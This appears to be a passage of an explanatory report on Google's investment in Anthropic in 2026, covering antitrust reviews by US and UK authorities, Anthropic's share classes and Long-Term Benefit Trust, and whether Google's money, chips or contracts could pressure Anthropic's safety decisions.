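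Google's contracts with Anthropic probably do more than its shares to weaken its incentive to compete. When a customer moves $1 million of spending from Gemini to Claude and buys through Google Cloud, Google takes in an estimated $230,000 to $420,000 in fees and computing sales. If Anthropic made a 30% profit on the same $1 million, Google's share of that profit would be about $40,000. Google has to pay costs out of the fees and computing sales, but an authority that looked only at the shares would miss most of the money Google receives.

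Giving up votes doesn't always make a stake legal. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the chemical company du Pont had violated Section 7 by owning 23% of General Motors, which bought paint and fabric from it. Du Pont had acquired the shares about 40 years earlier. A lower court then let du Pont keep the shares if it passed its votes on to its own shareholders, but in 1961 the Supreme Court rejected this and ordered du Pont to sell.

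The second case involved Dairy Farmers of America, a cooperative that partly owned two competing dairies. It had made its stake in one of them nonvoting, but in 2005 a federal appeals court allowed the Justice Department to pursue the case, holding that a stake could reduce competition even if it brought no control or influence.

A case against Google would still be difficult. Du Pont supplied about two-thirds of General Motors' paint, which made it easy to argue that its stake in the company had shut out other paint makers. Anthropic, by contrast, buys computing from several of Google's largest competitors. The government would have to show that Google's shares had reduced competition or were likely to, and there is no public evidence of that so far.

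### Did Google have to notify anyone?

Google probably didn't have to tell the US authorities about its 2026 investments in advance. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies must notify the FTC and the Justice Department of certain large deals and usually wait 30 days before completing them. But for stock purchases, this duty covers only voting securities, roughly those that let their holder vote for directors now or after conversion.

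Nonvoting shares therefore don't count. Notes that can turn into voting shares are exempt when an investor buys them, although the investor may have to notify the authorities before converting them. Google's notes can convert only into nonvoting shares, so converting them would probably be exempt too. But if Google sold a large block of its Class N stock, the buyer would generally receive voting shares and might have to notify the authorities.

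A purchase that is exempt from reporting can still be illegal, and the authorities can investigate it even decades later, as the du Pont case shows. But they have to find out about it some other way, and they lose the chance to examine it before the money is paid.

Such gaps worried the FTC well before Google invested in Anthropic. In 2021 it published a study of 616 acquisitions that Google, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft had made over about ten years without having to report them. Of these, 94 were above the size at which companies normally have to report a deal. Lina Khan, then the FTC's chair, said the agency needed to look for places where it might have "created loopholes".

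### What did the FTC find?

In January 2024 the FTC ordered Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI to provide documents about their partnerships. It acted under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. Axios' *FTC chair Khan* (2024) reported that Khan was looking for evidence that the cloud companies had demanded cloud spending, board seats or exclusivity in return for investing.

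The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report based on the agency's inquiry into these partnerships, cites press reports that Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic and that Anthropic had committed to spend more than that, at least $3 billion, on Google's cloud.

FTC staff found documents suggesting that several of the cloud companies saw their investments and cloud contracts as linked. One company listed the chance to win a large spending commitment first among its strategic reasons for its partnership. At least one of the companies had said publicly that its investment and its cloud contract were separate, because different teams negotiated them.

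Other findings are harder to apply to Google, because the FTC had to protect the companies' confidential information and often wrote only that something was true of "at least one" partnership. For example:

- One cloud company received weekly revenue figures and customer updates from its AI partner.
- One planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.
- One AI developer had to offer its models on its partner's cloud on the same terms as through its own service.
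- At least one partnership let the companies place engineers in each other's teams.

The FTC's findings may not all have applied to Google and Anthropic, since a reader can't tell how many of the most striking ones came from Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. Palazzolo, Holmes and Heeter argued in *Anthropic's Antitrust Advantage*, while the inquiry was under way, that Anthropic was much more independent of its cloud investors than OpenAI was. Microsoft, for instance, had access to the weights of OpenAI's GPT-4, the numbers that determine how the model behaves.

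#### Three warnings

FTC staff identified three things to watch. A cloud company might favor its partner and leave other AI developers short of computing capacity. The partner might find it hard to leave because of its contracts and because its software is written for one company's chips. The cloud company might also use its partner's technical and business information to build competing products.

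Some evidence supported the concern about capacity. In 2023 one of the cloud companies wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods. The shortage may have had little to do with partnerships, since demand was rising everywhere. But a startup that needs chips for a month has trouble competing with a customer that commits to spending billions of dollars.

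The staff also noted that the cloud companies were by far the largest source of money and computing for Anthropic and OpenAI. For Anthropic, at least the claim about money is out of date, since Google and Amazon supplied about $40 billion of the $228 billion it raised in 2026, or 18%.

#### Why nothing followed

The FTC staff's report does not try to determine whether the partnerships reduced competition. The staff described it as neither a legal nor an economic analysis, and it makes no finding about illegal conduct.

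Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, thought even the warnings went too far. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he backed publishing the facts but objected that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the industry. He advised readers to skip the section containing the warnings or read it "with tremendous skepticism".

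Three days later Ferguson replaced Khan as chair. That August, Troutman Pepper Locke's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's significance under the new administration as uncertain. But Ferguson had written in the same statement that the FTC must make sure large technology companies don't control AI developers in order to weaken them as competitors. Khan and Ferguson disagreed mainly about how much the FTC could conclude from the documents it had.

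### Why did the UK decide it couldn't intervene?

The CMA can review a deal only if two businesses "cease to be distinct", meaning they come under common ownership or control. The lowest level of control that counts is *material influence*, the ability to significantly affect the other company's commercial policy. This influence could come from votes or board seats, from supplying something the company can't do without, or from lending it money it depends on.

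For example, a lender that could stop a company from entering a new market by threatening to withdraw a loan might have material influence without owning any shares, but one that only gave advice, which the company often ignored, probably would not.

The CMA asked for comments on Google's partnership in July 2024 and opened a formal inquiry on 24 October, according to its case page, *Alphabet Inc. (Google LLC) / Anthropic merger inquiry* (2024). It closed the case less than four weeks later. The CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) gives the reasons for closing it, with many figures blacked out.

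Google had no votes and could not appoint a director, and its notes could convert only into nonvoting shares. The most difficult evidence was a side letter, a separate agreement that gave Google the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. The companies signed the first version in October 2022, about four months before the press reported Google's first investment. They signed the latest in August 2024, while the CMA was looking into the partnership.

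The CMA accepted that consultation rights could help an investor influence a company. But other investors in Anthropic had the same or similar rights, and their interests might differ from Google's. The CMA also read many internal documents and found no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google. The two companies communicated often, mostly about technical matters such as making Claude work on Google's cloud.

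It also looked at whether Anthropic depended on Google. In 2023 Amazon was Anthropic's primary cloud provider, Anthropic sold Claude directly and through both Amazon and Google, and it continued to raise money from a range of investors. None of the supply or funding agreements required Anthropic to get Google's consent before acting.

The CMA's finding is stronger evidence than the companies' public statements, because the CMA saw the contracts and internal documents. The East Anglian Daily Times quoted Anthropic as welcoming the decision and calling itself an independent company. But the CMA decided only that it lacked jurisdiction, so it did not have to decide whether Google might compete less hard because it owned part of Anthropic, or whether the partnership was bad for customers.

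#### A dispute about the deadline

The CMA normally has four months to refer a completed deal for an in-depth investigation. The period starts once the deal is complete and its important facts have become public or reached the CMA. Google's 2023 investments had been in the news for much longer than that, but the CMA relied on the side letter, which it had discovered in April 2024 while investigating Amazon's partnership with Anthropic.

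The law firm Weil criticized this approach. The CMA treated the side letter as important enough to restart the four-month period, even though its contents apparently didn't affect the result. Weil has a point, since companies can't plan around a deadline that restarts whenever they update a document. But if the period started with the first press report, a company could hide its most important rights in a private letter and wait four months.

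### Why did the Justice Department drop its demand for a sale?

The Justice Department came closest to making Google sell its stake in Anthropic, in a case about internet search. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising. The Department's first proposal for restoring competition, filed that November, would have barred Google from owning any interest in a company whose AI product could compete with its search engine. The Department feared that Google would use AI to protect its search monopoly.

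An AI company in which Google had invested, evidently Anthropic, opposed the proposal in a February 2025 court filing that the law firm Mintz (2025) quotes. It argued that a forced sale would lower its market value and damage its ability to develop new products. Its much larger competitors would then gain, which was the kind of harm the Department wanted to prevent.

The argument was self-interested but reasonable. Google's stake was worth more than twice what Anthropic raised in its March 2025 funding round, so finding buyers for Google's shares could have drawn money away from Anthropic. A court could have reduced that risk by giving Google several years to sell.

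The Justice Department withdrew the demand on 7 March 2025. Its *Executive Summary of Plaintiffs’ Revised Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) says that evidence gathered since November had shown a risk of "unintended consequences in the evolving AI space". The Department said it was still concerned that Google could use its money to influence AI companies, and asked instead that Google notify the government before investing in them so that officials could review the investments.

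Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025) reported that the new proposal would let Google keep its existing stakes. Advance notice would have filled the gap left by the exemption for nonvoting shares. It would have let officials see the terms of an investment before deciding whether to go to court, but it would not have stopped Google from investing.

By the time Judge Mehta ruled on remedies in September 2025, the government was no longer asking him to make Google sell its stakes in AI companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* (2025) reports that he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser or to order a possible later sale of its Android operating system. Instead, he restricted Google's conduct, including by banning exclusive contracts.

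The ban also covers contracts for distributing the Gemini app, which may help Anthropic because Google can't pay a phone maker to carry Gemini and exclude Claude. Mehta issued the final judgment in December 2025, and it lasts six years, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). The ruling left Google's stake in place but did not decide whether the stake was legal under Section 7, which the case did not concern.

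### What has happened since April 2026?

No competition authority appears to have publicly opened a review of the April commitment. None stopped it, and Google had paid $30 billion by 20 November. Authorities may still have looked into it privately, because US merger notifications are confidential and authorities often ask questions before they announce an investigation.

In February 2024 the French competition authority began a study of generative AI that covered Google's and Amazon's investments in Anthropic. The European Commission was then considering whether it could review Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. European Union merger law normally applies only when one company gains control of another, a stricter test than material influence, so a nonvoting stake of 13% would be unlikely to qualify.

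The best-known competition lawsuit involving Google and Anthropic was brought by private plaintiffs and does not concern Google's stake. Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing down AI development.

Google's stake in Anthropic could make the plaintiffs' story more plausible, and Google also owns shares in SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI. But owning part of a competitor doesn't prove an agreement with it. The plaintiffs would still need evidence that the companies had agreed to slow down, and had not simply expressed similar opinions.

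#### Is Khan right?

When Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, Khan told Axios that Amazon's and Google's stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators, according to Lichtenberg. She had warned in January 2025, when the FTC published its staff report, that such partnerships could lock AI developers in, deprive startups of computing resources and reveal sensitive information.

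Khan is right that the conflicts exist, and Anthropic acknowledges them in its prospectus. The CMA's decision doesn't resolve her concern, because it was about whether Google could influence Anthropic. Google could learn Anthropic's prices, or decide to compete with it less aggressively, without influencing Anthropic's decisions.

The best counterargument is that a conflict of interest doesn't necessarily harm competition. Claude and Gemini both kept growing fast in 2026. Customers could also choose OpenAI, which would gain business if Google and Anthropic raised their prices. Without Google's money and chips, Anthropic might have been a weaker competitor to both Google and OpenAI.

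This reply is more convincing for Anthropic than for the startups Khan mentioned. A large, growing customer can buy from several suppliers and negotiate with them. A new AI developer can't offer Google a contract worth $121.3 billion, and it may have to wait for chips that Anthropic has already reserved. Anthropic's success doesn't show that startups can get enough capacity.

### Does the larger investment change the analysis?

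Google's share of Anthropic has barely changed since the authorities last examined it, but the commercial relationship is far larger:

| | 2024 to early 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's stake | About 14%, nonvoting | 13.4%, nonvoting |
| Google's investment | $2.55 billion, as cited by the FTC | About $33 billion |
| Value of the stake | About $8.6 billion | About $147 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending with Google | At least $3 billion, as reported | $121.3 billion |

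The extra money gives Google no new votes, which are the most obvious source of influence. It also has little effect on Google's incentive to win any particular customer from Anthropic, because that incentive depends on Google's percentage of Anthropic's profit, which is slightly lower than before. But Anthropic now has far more customers, so a small loss of competition would harm the public more than before.

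The argument that Anthropic depended on Google financially was probably strongest in April, when Anthropic had much less money and Google might have been able to pressure it by threatening to withhold the contingent $30 billion. By late November, Google's last $10 billion equaled only about 4% of Anthropic's September cash and investments plus the money from its listing.

Anthropic's reliance on Google for computing is a better reason for authorities to look at the stake again. If all of Broadcom's leases are for Google's TPUs, those leases and Google's cloud contract make up about 31% of Anthropic's total computing commitments. Anthropic has other suppliers, but replacing almost a third of its planned computing would be slow and expensive.

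An authority would also want to read the passages that Anthropic blacked out. The CMA considered it important that Anthropic didn't need Google's consent to act, but Google's later financing depends partly on terms in certain computing contracts. Those terms give Google little influence if they only confirm that Anthropic has arranged enough capacity, but they could give Google a say in one of Anthropic's most important decisions if they discourage it from moving work to another company's chips.

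The CMA's 2024 decision would not prevent a new review, because it covered the partnership only "in its current form". Anthropic's UK revenue is also probably now high enough to meet one of the CMA's tests for a review. In 2024, the CMA found that this revenue was no more than £70 million a year, the threshold at the time. The threshold is now £100 million, or about $126 million at the exchange rate the CMA used, which is only 0.4% of Anthropic's worldwide revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

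The CMA would still have to find that Google has material influence over Anthropic, and there is still little evidence of that. It would have until about 20 March 2027, when the four-month period for Google's latest purchase ends.

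## Does Google's money affect Anthropic's independence and safety governance?

Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote on ordinary matters, but its money could still have an indirect effect. Anthropic has to keep growing to pay for the computing it has ordered from Google and others, so a safety decision that slows sales, such as delaying a model, is expensive. Anthropic would face most of that cost no matter who had invested. The revenue targets in Google's contract add little to it because Anthropic now has so much cash.

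### Who controls Anthropic after the listing?

Anthropic has five classes of stock. Three of them carry no claim on profits and exist only to distribute votes:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and employees | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| N | Google, Amazon and other business partners | None, except where the law requires one | Same as Class A |
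| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Zinner reports that the general vote elects three of the seven directors and the trust elects the other four. Public shareholders have little more formal power than Google. The prospectus warns that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

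The founders' majority doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares they own, so they can give away most of their wealth and still keep their majority. If most of them can't agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes. The share lapses once the founders' company has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days.

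The trust's majority is narrow. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, notes that one of the trust's four board seats was vacant on 7 October 2026, shortly before the listing. Under the charter then in force, the trust's directors lost their majority through that single vacancy, which left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by stockholders. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

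#### Who would decide to delay a model?

Anthropic's executives decide when a model is ready, and the board supervises them. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus gives the trust's trustees no authority over daily management or strategy. They can advise the company and replace the directors they elect.

The board also has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* lists its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust elected both. If the executives wanted to release a model that the committee thought unsafe, its members could take the matter to the full board. The trustees could support them by replacing any other trust-elected directors who disagreed, but that would be slow if the release were planned for the following week.

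Google has no formal role at any point in this process.

### Could Google vote to weaken the trust?

Google couldn't vote to weaken the trust under any of the rules Anthropic is known to have used, though those rules have changed several times.

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described the original rules for changing the Trust. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change, or a large enough majority of stockholders could impose one without the trustees. The required majority was to grow over time, as Anthropic's technology became more powerful.

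*Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post about the 2024 version of the charter, found that changing the trust's powers required both a large stockholder vote and the support of 75% of the board. One way to pass the stockholder vote was with 85% of the voting power. Nonvoting preferred stock didn't count toward that total, so Google's investment gave it no vote on these changes.

By early October 2026, the charter did not allow anyone to convert the trust's share into ordinary stock without the trust's consent. loops found no way in the charter for stockholders to override the trust, but suspected that the separate trust agreement contained one.

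Anthropic published the trust agreement with its prospectus later that month. Mowshowitz read the prospectus closely and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. The employees' share of that power presumably comes from their Class E stock. Rijo found that holders lose this stock if they go to work for a rival, so Google couldn't gain votes by hiring Anthropic's staff.

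If Mowshowitz is right, the people best placed to weaken the trust work at Anthropic. Google would have to persuade them.

#### The votes that the law requires

Holders of Class N stock do get a vote where the law requires one. Under Delaware law, holders of a class of stock generally vote separately on a charter change that would weaken that class's rights. If Anthropic tried to halve the dividends on Class N stock, for example, its holders would have to approve the change.

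Reducing the trust's seats from four to three would probably not trigger such a vote, because Class N stock would keep the same rights. Google also couldn't decide a class vote alone, because Amazon owns more Class N stock and other suppliers hold some too. Anthropic has put another 846.8 million Class N shares into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg.

#### Could Google sue?

Google owns enough Anthropic stock to sue if it thinks the directors have failed to balance profit against the company's public purpose. Delaware law gives this right to stockholders of public benefit corporations. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough, even if they carry no votes.

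But the same law protects directors who make an informed decision without a personal conflict of interest, unless no sensible person would have approved it. A lawsuit over a three-month delay for safety testing would probably fail.

Google might also be able to enforce the trust agreement. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay written before the agreement became public, pointed to an earlier description of the trust that gave enforcement rights to groups of stockholders who had held a large enough percentage of Anthropic's equity for long enough. Google has held a large stake since 2023 and might qualify if nonvoting shares count. Enforcement would let Google make the trustees follow the agreement, but not change their powers.

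### What happens to the votes if Google sells?

Google can't gain votes by moving its shares to a subsidiary, but selling them to an unaffiliated buyer would generally turn them into voting Class A stock.

A single buyer of Google's entire stake of 1.77 billion shares would own about a sixth of all Class A stock, based on share counts after the listing. Class A stock has only 49.9% of the general vote, so the buyer would have about 8% of that vote, and the founders could still choose all three directors elected by it.

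A large buyer was a more serious worry before the listing, and the ceiling on Google's stake helped limit that risk. The founders' share now offers much stronger protection, but it may eventually lapse. If it did, the buyer's sixth of the Class A votes could become a sixth of the whole general vote.

Anthropic plans to divide its board into three groups, whose members will serve three-year terms, once the founders' share is gone, KSL reports. A hostile buyer would then need more than one annual election to replace the directors elected by stockholders, and the trust would still choose most of the board.

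Google could instead threaten to sell its shares quickly and push down the price, which would hurt employees and make it harder for Anthropic to raise money. But Google would bear much of the loss itself, so the threat isn't very convincing.

### What if a safety delay puts a revenue target at risk?

A safety delay could make Anthropic miss the twelve-month revenue target attached to Google's last $10 billion.

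Suppose Anthropic earns $20 billion a quarter and expects a new model to raise this to $25 billion. The target is $85 billion at the end of the fourth quarter. Then its safety team finds a problem and asks for three more months:

| | Release on time | Release three months late |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters 1 to 3 | $60 billion | $60 billion |
| Quarter 4 | $25 billion | $20 billion |
| Revenue for quarters 1 to 4 | $85 billion | $80 billion |
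| Quarter 5 | $25 billion | $25 billion |
| Revenue for quarters 2 to 5 | $90 billion | $85 billion |

Anthropic would miss the target by $5 billion, and Google could hold back the $10 billion. Three months later, Anthropic would reach $85 billion and could ask again if the target hadn't risen.

The delay would therefore cost Anthropic $5 billion in sales and make Google's $10 billion arrive three months late. If Anthropic borrowed $10 billion elsewhere for those three months at 9% a year, the rate Broadcom charges it, the interest would be $225 million, less than a twentieth of the lost sales. An executive who was willing to give up $5 billion in sales for safety would be unlikely to cancel the delay to save another $225 million.

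Anthropic could also avoid the problem by asking Google for the money before it postponed the model.

#### When would the target matter more?

The example assumes the target stays at $85 billion. If it rose to $95 billion in the next quarter, Anthropic would miss it again. The actual targets are secret.

A three-month delay just before the December 2030 deadline could put the full $10 billion at risk. That money would come as a note, so Anthropic would lose financing rather than income.

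The target mattered more in April 2026, when Anthropic had much less cash. The listing therefore reduced Google's leverage more than any change to the contract could have, except removing the target.

### How do fixed bills affect safety decisions?

Anthropic's purchase commitments probably create more pressure than the revenue targets. The company owes Google at least $16.5 billion a year on average, or about $4.1 billion a quarter, even if it isn't ready to release a new model.

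During a delay, Anthropic could still use the computing it was paying for to serve customers with its existing models, test the new one or do other research. But if several models came out late, its bills would rise faster than its revenue.

Google's contract is only one source of this financial pressure. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, reported that Anthropic has $417 billion of future leases for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic must pay for these leases regardless of who owns its stock, so it would face much of the same pressure even if Google sold every share.

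The founders and employees also have their own financial reasons to want growth. Each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave about $4 billion each. Many employees own shares too, so a safety delay that lowered the share price would cost them money even if Google applied no pressure.

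Anthropic can afford a delay for now with the money from its listing. The pressure to avoid one will be greater from late 2027, when its bills rise sharply and it may have spent much of that money.

### Could Google use its chips or its marketplace as leverage?

Google could make a safety decision harder for Anthropic by controlling when Anthropic gets TPUs. For example, Anthropic might need thousands of extra chips for a month to retrain a model that had behaved dangerously in tests. If Google said it had none to spare, Anthropic could wait, take chips from paying customers, or release the model with weaker fixes.

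Google could cause this without intending to, by giving Gemini priority during a chip shortage. Anthropic's other suppliers and the cash from its listing limit the risk, but only if someone has suitable chips to sell.

Google also has leverage because it sells Claude through its cloud marketplace and might object to a safety measure that annoyed its customers. For example, if Anthropic wanted to check the identity of everyone who used Claude for advanced biology, Google could ask for an exception for its large drug company customers or promote Gemini to them instead.

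Anthropic could refuse and sell to those customers directly, but refusing would be harder if Amazon and Microsoft wanted the same exception.

Google has conflicting interests in when Anthropic releases its models, however. As a shareholder, it would want Anthropic to release a profitable model on time, but it might also welcome a delay because its own Gemini models compete with Claude. It could also lose a lot if Claude caused a disaster, both on its Anthropic shares and through new laws that might follow. Critics who say that Google's money pushes Anthropic towards early releases therefore have to explain why Google would want them.

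### What if Anthropic couldn't pay?

Suppliers would have the most influence if Anthropic ran short of money. Some defaults would make a large part of its lease payments to Broadcom due immediately.

A supplier in that position could offer to wait for its money if Anthropic released a model sooner, raised prices or cut research that doesn't earn money, including safety research. The founders and the trust's directors could still vote, but they would be choosing between the supplier's demands and possible bankruptcy.

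Zinner points out that these contractual rights don't show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic. Suppliers would gain that power only if Anthropic's revenue fell severely, or if investors stopped funding the company in a year when its bills were much larger.

### Did Google influence Anthropic's decisions in 2026?

The best evidence would come from private messages and internal documents. Britain's competition authority read many of these in 2024 and found no sign that Anthropic was deferring to Google. But it finished its review before Google invested another $30 billion, so its finding is weak evidence about 2026. Two public episodes from early 2026 provide some evidence, but neither is conclusive.

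#### The weaker promise to pause

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans to use as its models become more capable. Earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't make a more dangerous model safe enough. The new version largely dropped this commitment to pause on its own and separated Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on risk.

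Anthropic argued that the world could become less safe if careful developers stopped while less careful ones continued. It took a similar position in its prospectus. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators in the company but won't slow development of the most advanced models unless the rest of the industry does too.

The new policy is good for investors because it makes an expensive pause less likely. Google signed its investment agreement the following month, and the companies may already have been negotiating when the policy changed. Anthropic had also just raised $30 billion from other investors and faced strong competition from OpenAI. All of these could have encouraged the change, as could a sincere belief that pausing while competitors continued was a mistake. The dates can't show which of these mattered, or whether Google had a view on the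 policy.

The change weakens the protection that Anthropic's governance offers. Directors can cite a firm promise to pause when investors complain about a delay, but without one they have to defend each delay on its own merits.

#### The dispute with the Pentagon

The second episode began when Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labeling the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth initially said that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this rule would have forced Google to choose between its military contracts and Anthropic.

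Google told its cloud customers that they could keep using Claude for work unrelated to defense. It signed its investment agreement with Anthropic in March, the same month the Pentagon formally applied the label. Some Google employees, including chief scientist Jeff Dean, supported Anthropic in court in a personal capacity.

That spring, Google agreed to let the Pentagon, which Anthropic had lost as a customer, use Gemini for classified work. Google was therefore willing to sell to the Pentagon while keeping Anthropic as a customer and investment.

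The dispute is useful evidence because Anthropic's decision was costly. Anthropic kept its restrictions even though it depended on large suppliers that did business with the military and was about to take billions of dollars from one of them. That counts against the idea that Anthropic gives up its principles whenever they might inconvenience Google. But the dispute doesn't show what Google asked for in private, and Google's public support for Anthropic was also good for Google's own cloud sales.

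### How well does the trust protect safety?

The trust seems well protected against Google. Anthropic (2026) says that the trustees are independent of its managers and investors and own no equity in the company. They therefore wouldn't lose money if a delay lowered Anthropic's share price. The existing trustees choose new ones by majority vote, so Google can't appoint a sympathetic one.

Critics mostly doubt whether the trust would use its power, or keep it.

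#### Secrecy

For three years, outsiders couldn't read the rules governing the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that stockholders might be able to override the trustees and that Anthropic hadn't said how large a majority that would take. On 22 October 2026, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*, a German translation of a Wall Street Journal article, still complained of undisclosed terms.

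Anthropic published the trust agreement four days later, which answers much of this criticism, but the override remains. The 2023 account on the Harvard forum described the override as a "failsafe" in case the trustees acted badly, and the trust as a "modest experiment". That is a reasonable defence for a new institution with little experience, but the override means that the trust can restrain the people able to use it only as long as they accept that restraint.

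#### Expertise

Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but "not an AI safety body". In October 2026 its four members were Neil Shah, who runs a global health organization; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, former chair of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

Anthropic says in its prospectus that the trust is meant to bring together experts in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trust's members in October covered most of those fields, but none was known mainly for work on AI safety. They might be very good at noticing that a company was hiding bad news, but less able to judge whether a technical test of a model was good enough.

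Trustees serve one-year terms that the trust can renew, and the trust's membership has changed quickly. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined. By October he was no longer a trustee, and the trust had four members and one empty seat. New trustees need time to learn how the company works, and until then they have to rely more on what its managers tell them.

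#### Independence from the founders

The trust is less independent of Anthropic's founders than of Google. Because the trust controls most board seats, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and exempts it from the rule that only independent directors may sit on its nominating committee. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. According to Zinner, the trustees must also notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee.

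The founders could use the advance notice to argue against a trustee they expected to be difficult, though it doesn't give them a veto, and their advice may be useful because they know the company well. They also have a majority of the general vote and, on Mowshowitz's reading, can overrule the trust if employees agree.

Anthropic answers that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This will probably reassure people who trust the founders, because the founders can resist an investor who wants faster releases, but it will be much less reassuring to anyone who worries that the founders themselves will take too many risks. Google's lack of votes doesn't solve that problem, and a more powerful outside shareholder might even have been a useful check on them.

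Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first in a planned annual series, ends with a commentary from the trust, which gives the public some chance to see what the trustees think. The commentaries will be most valuable if the trustees describe disagreements with the company, for example if they think it released a model too soon.
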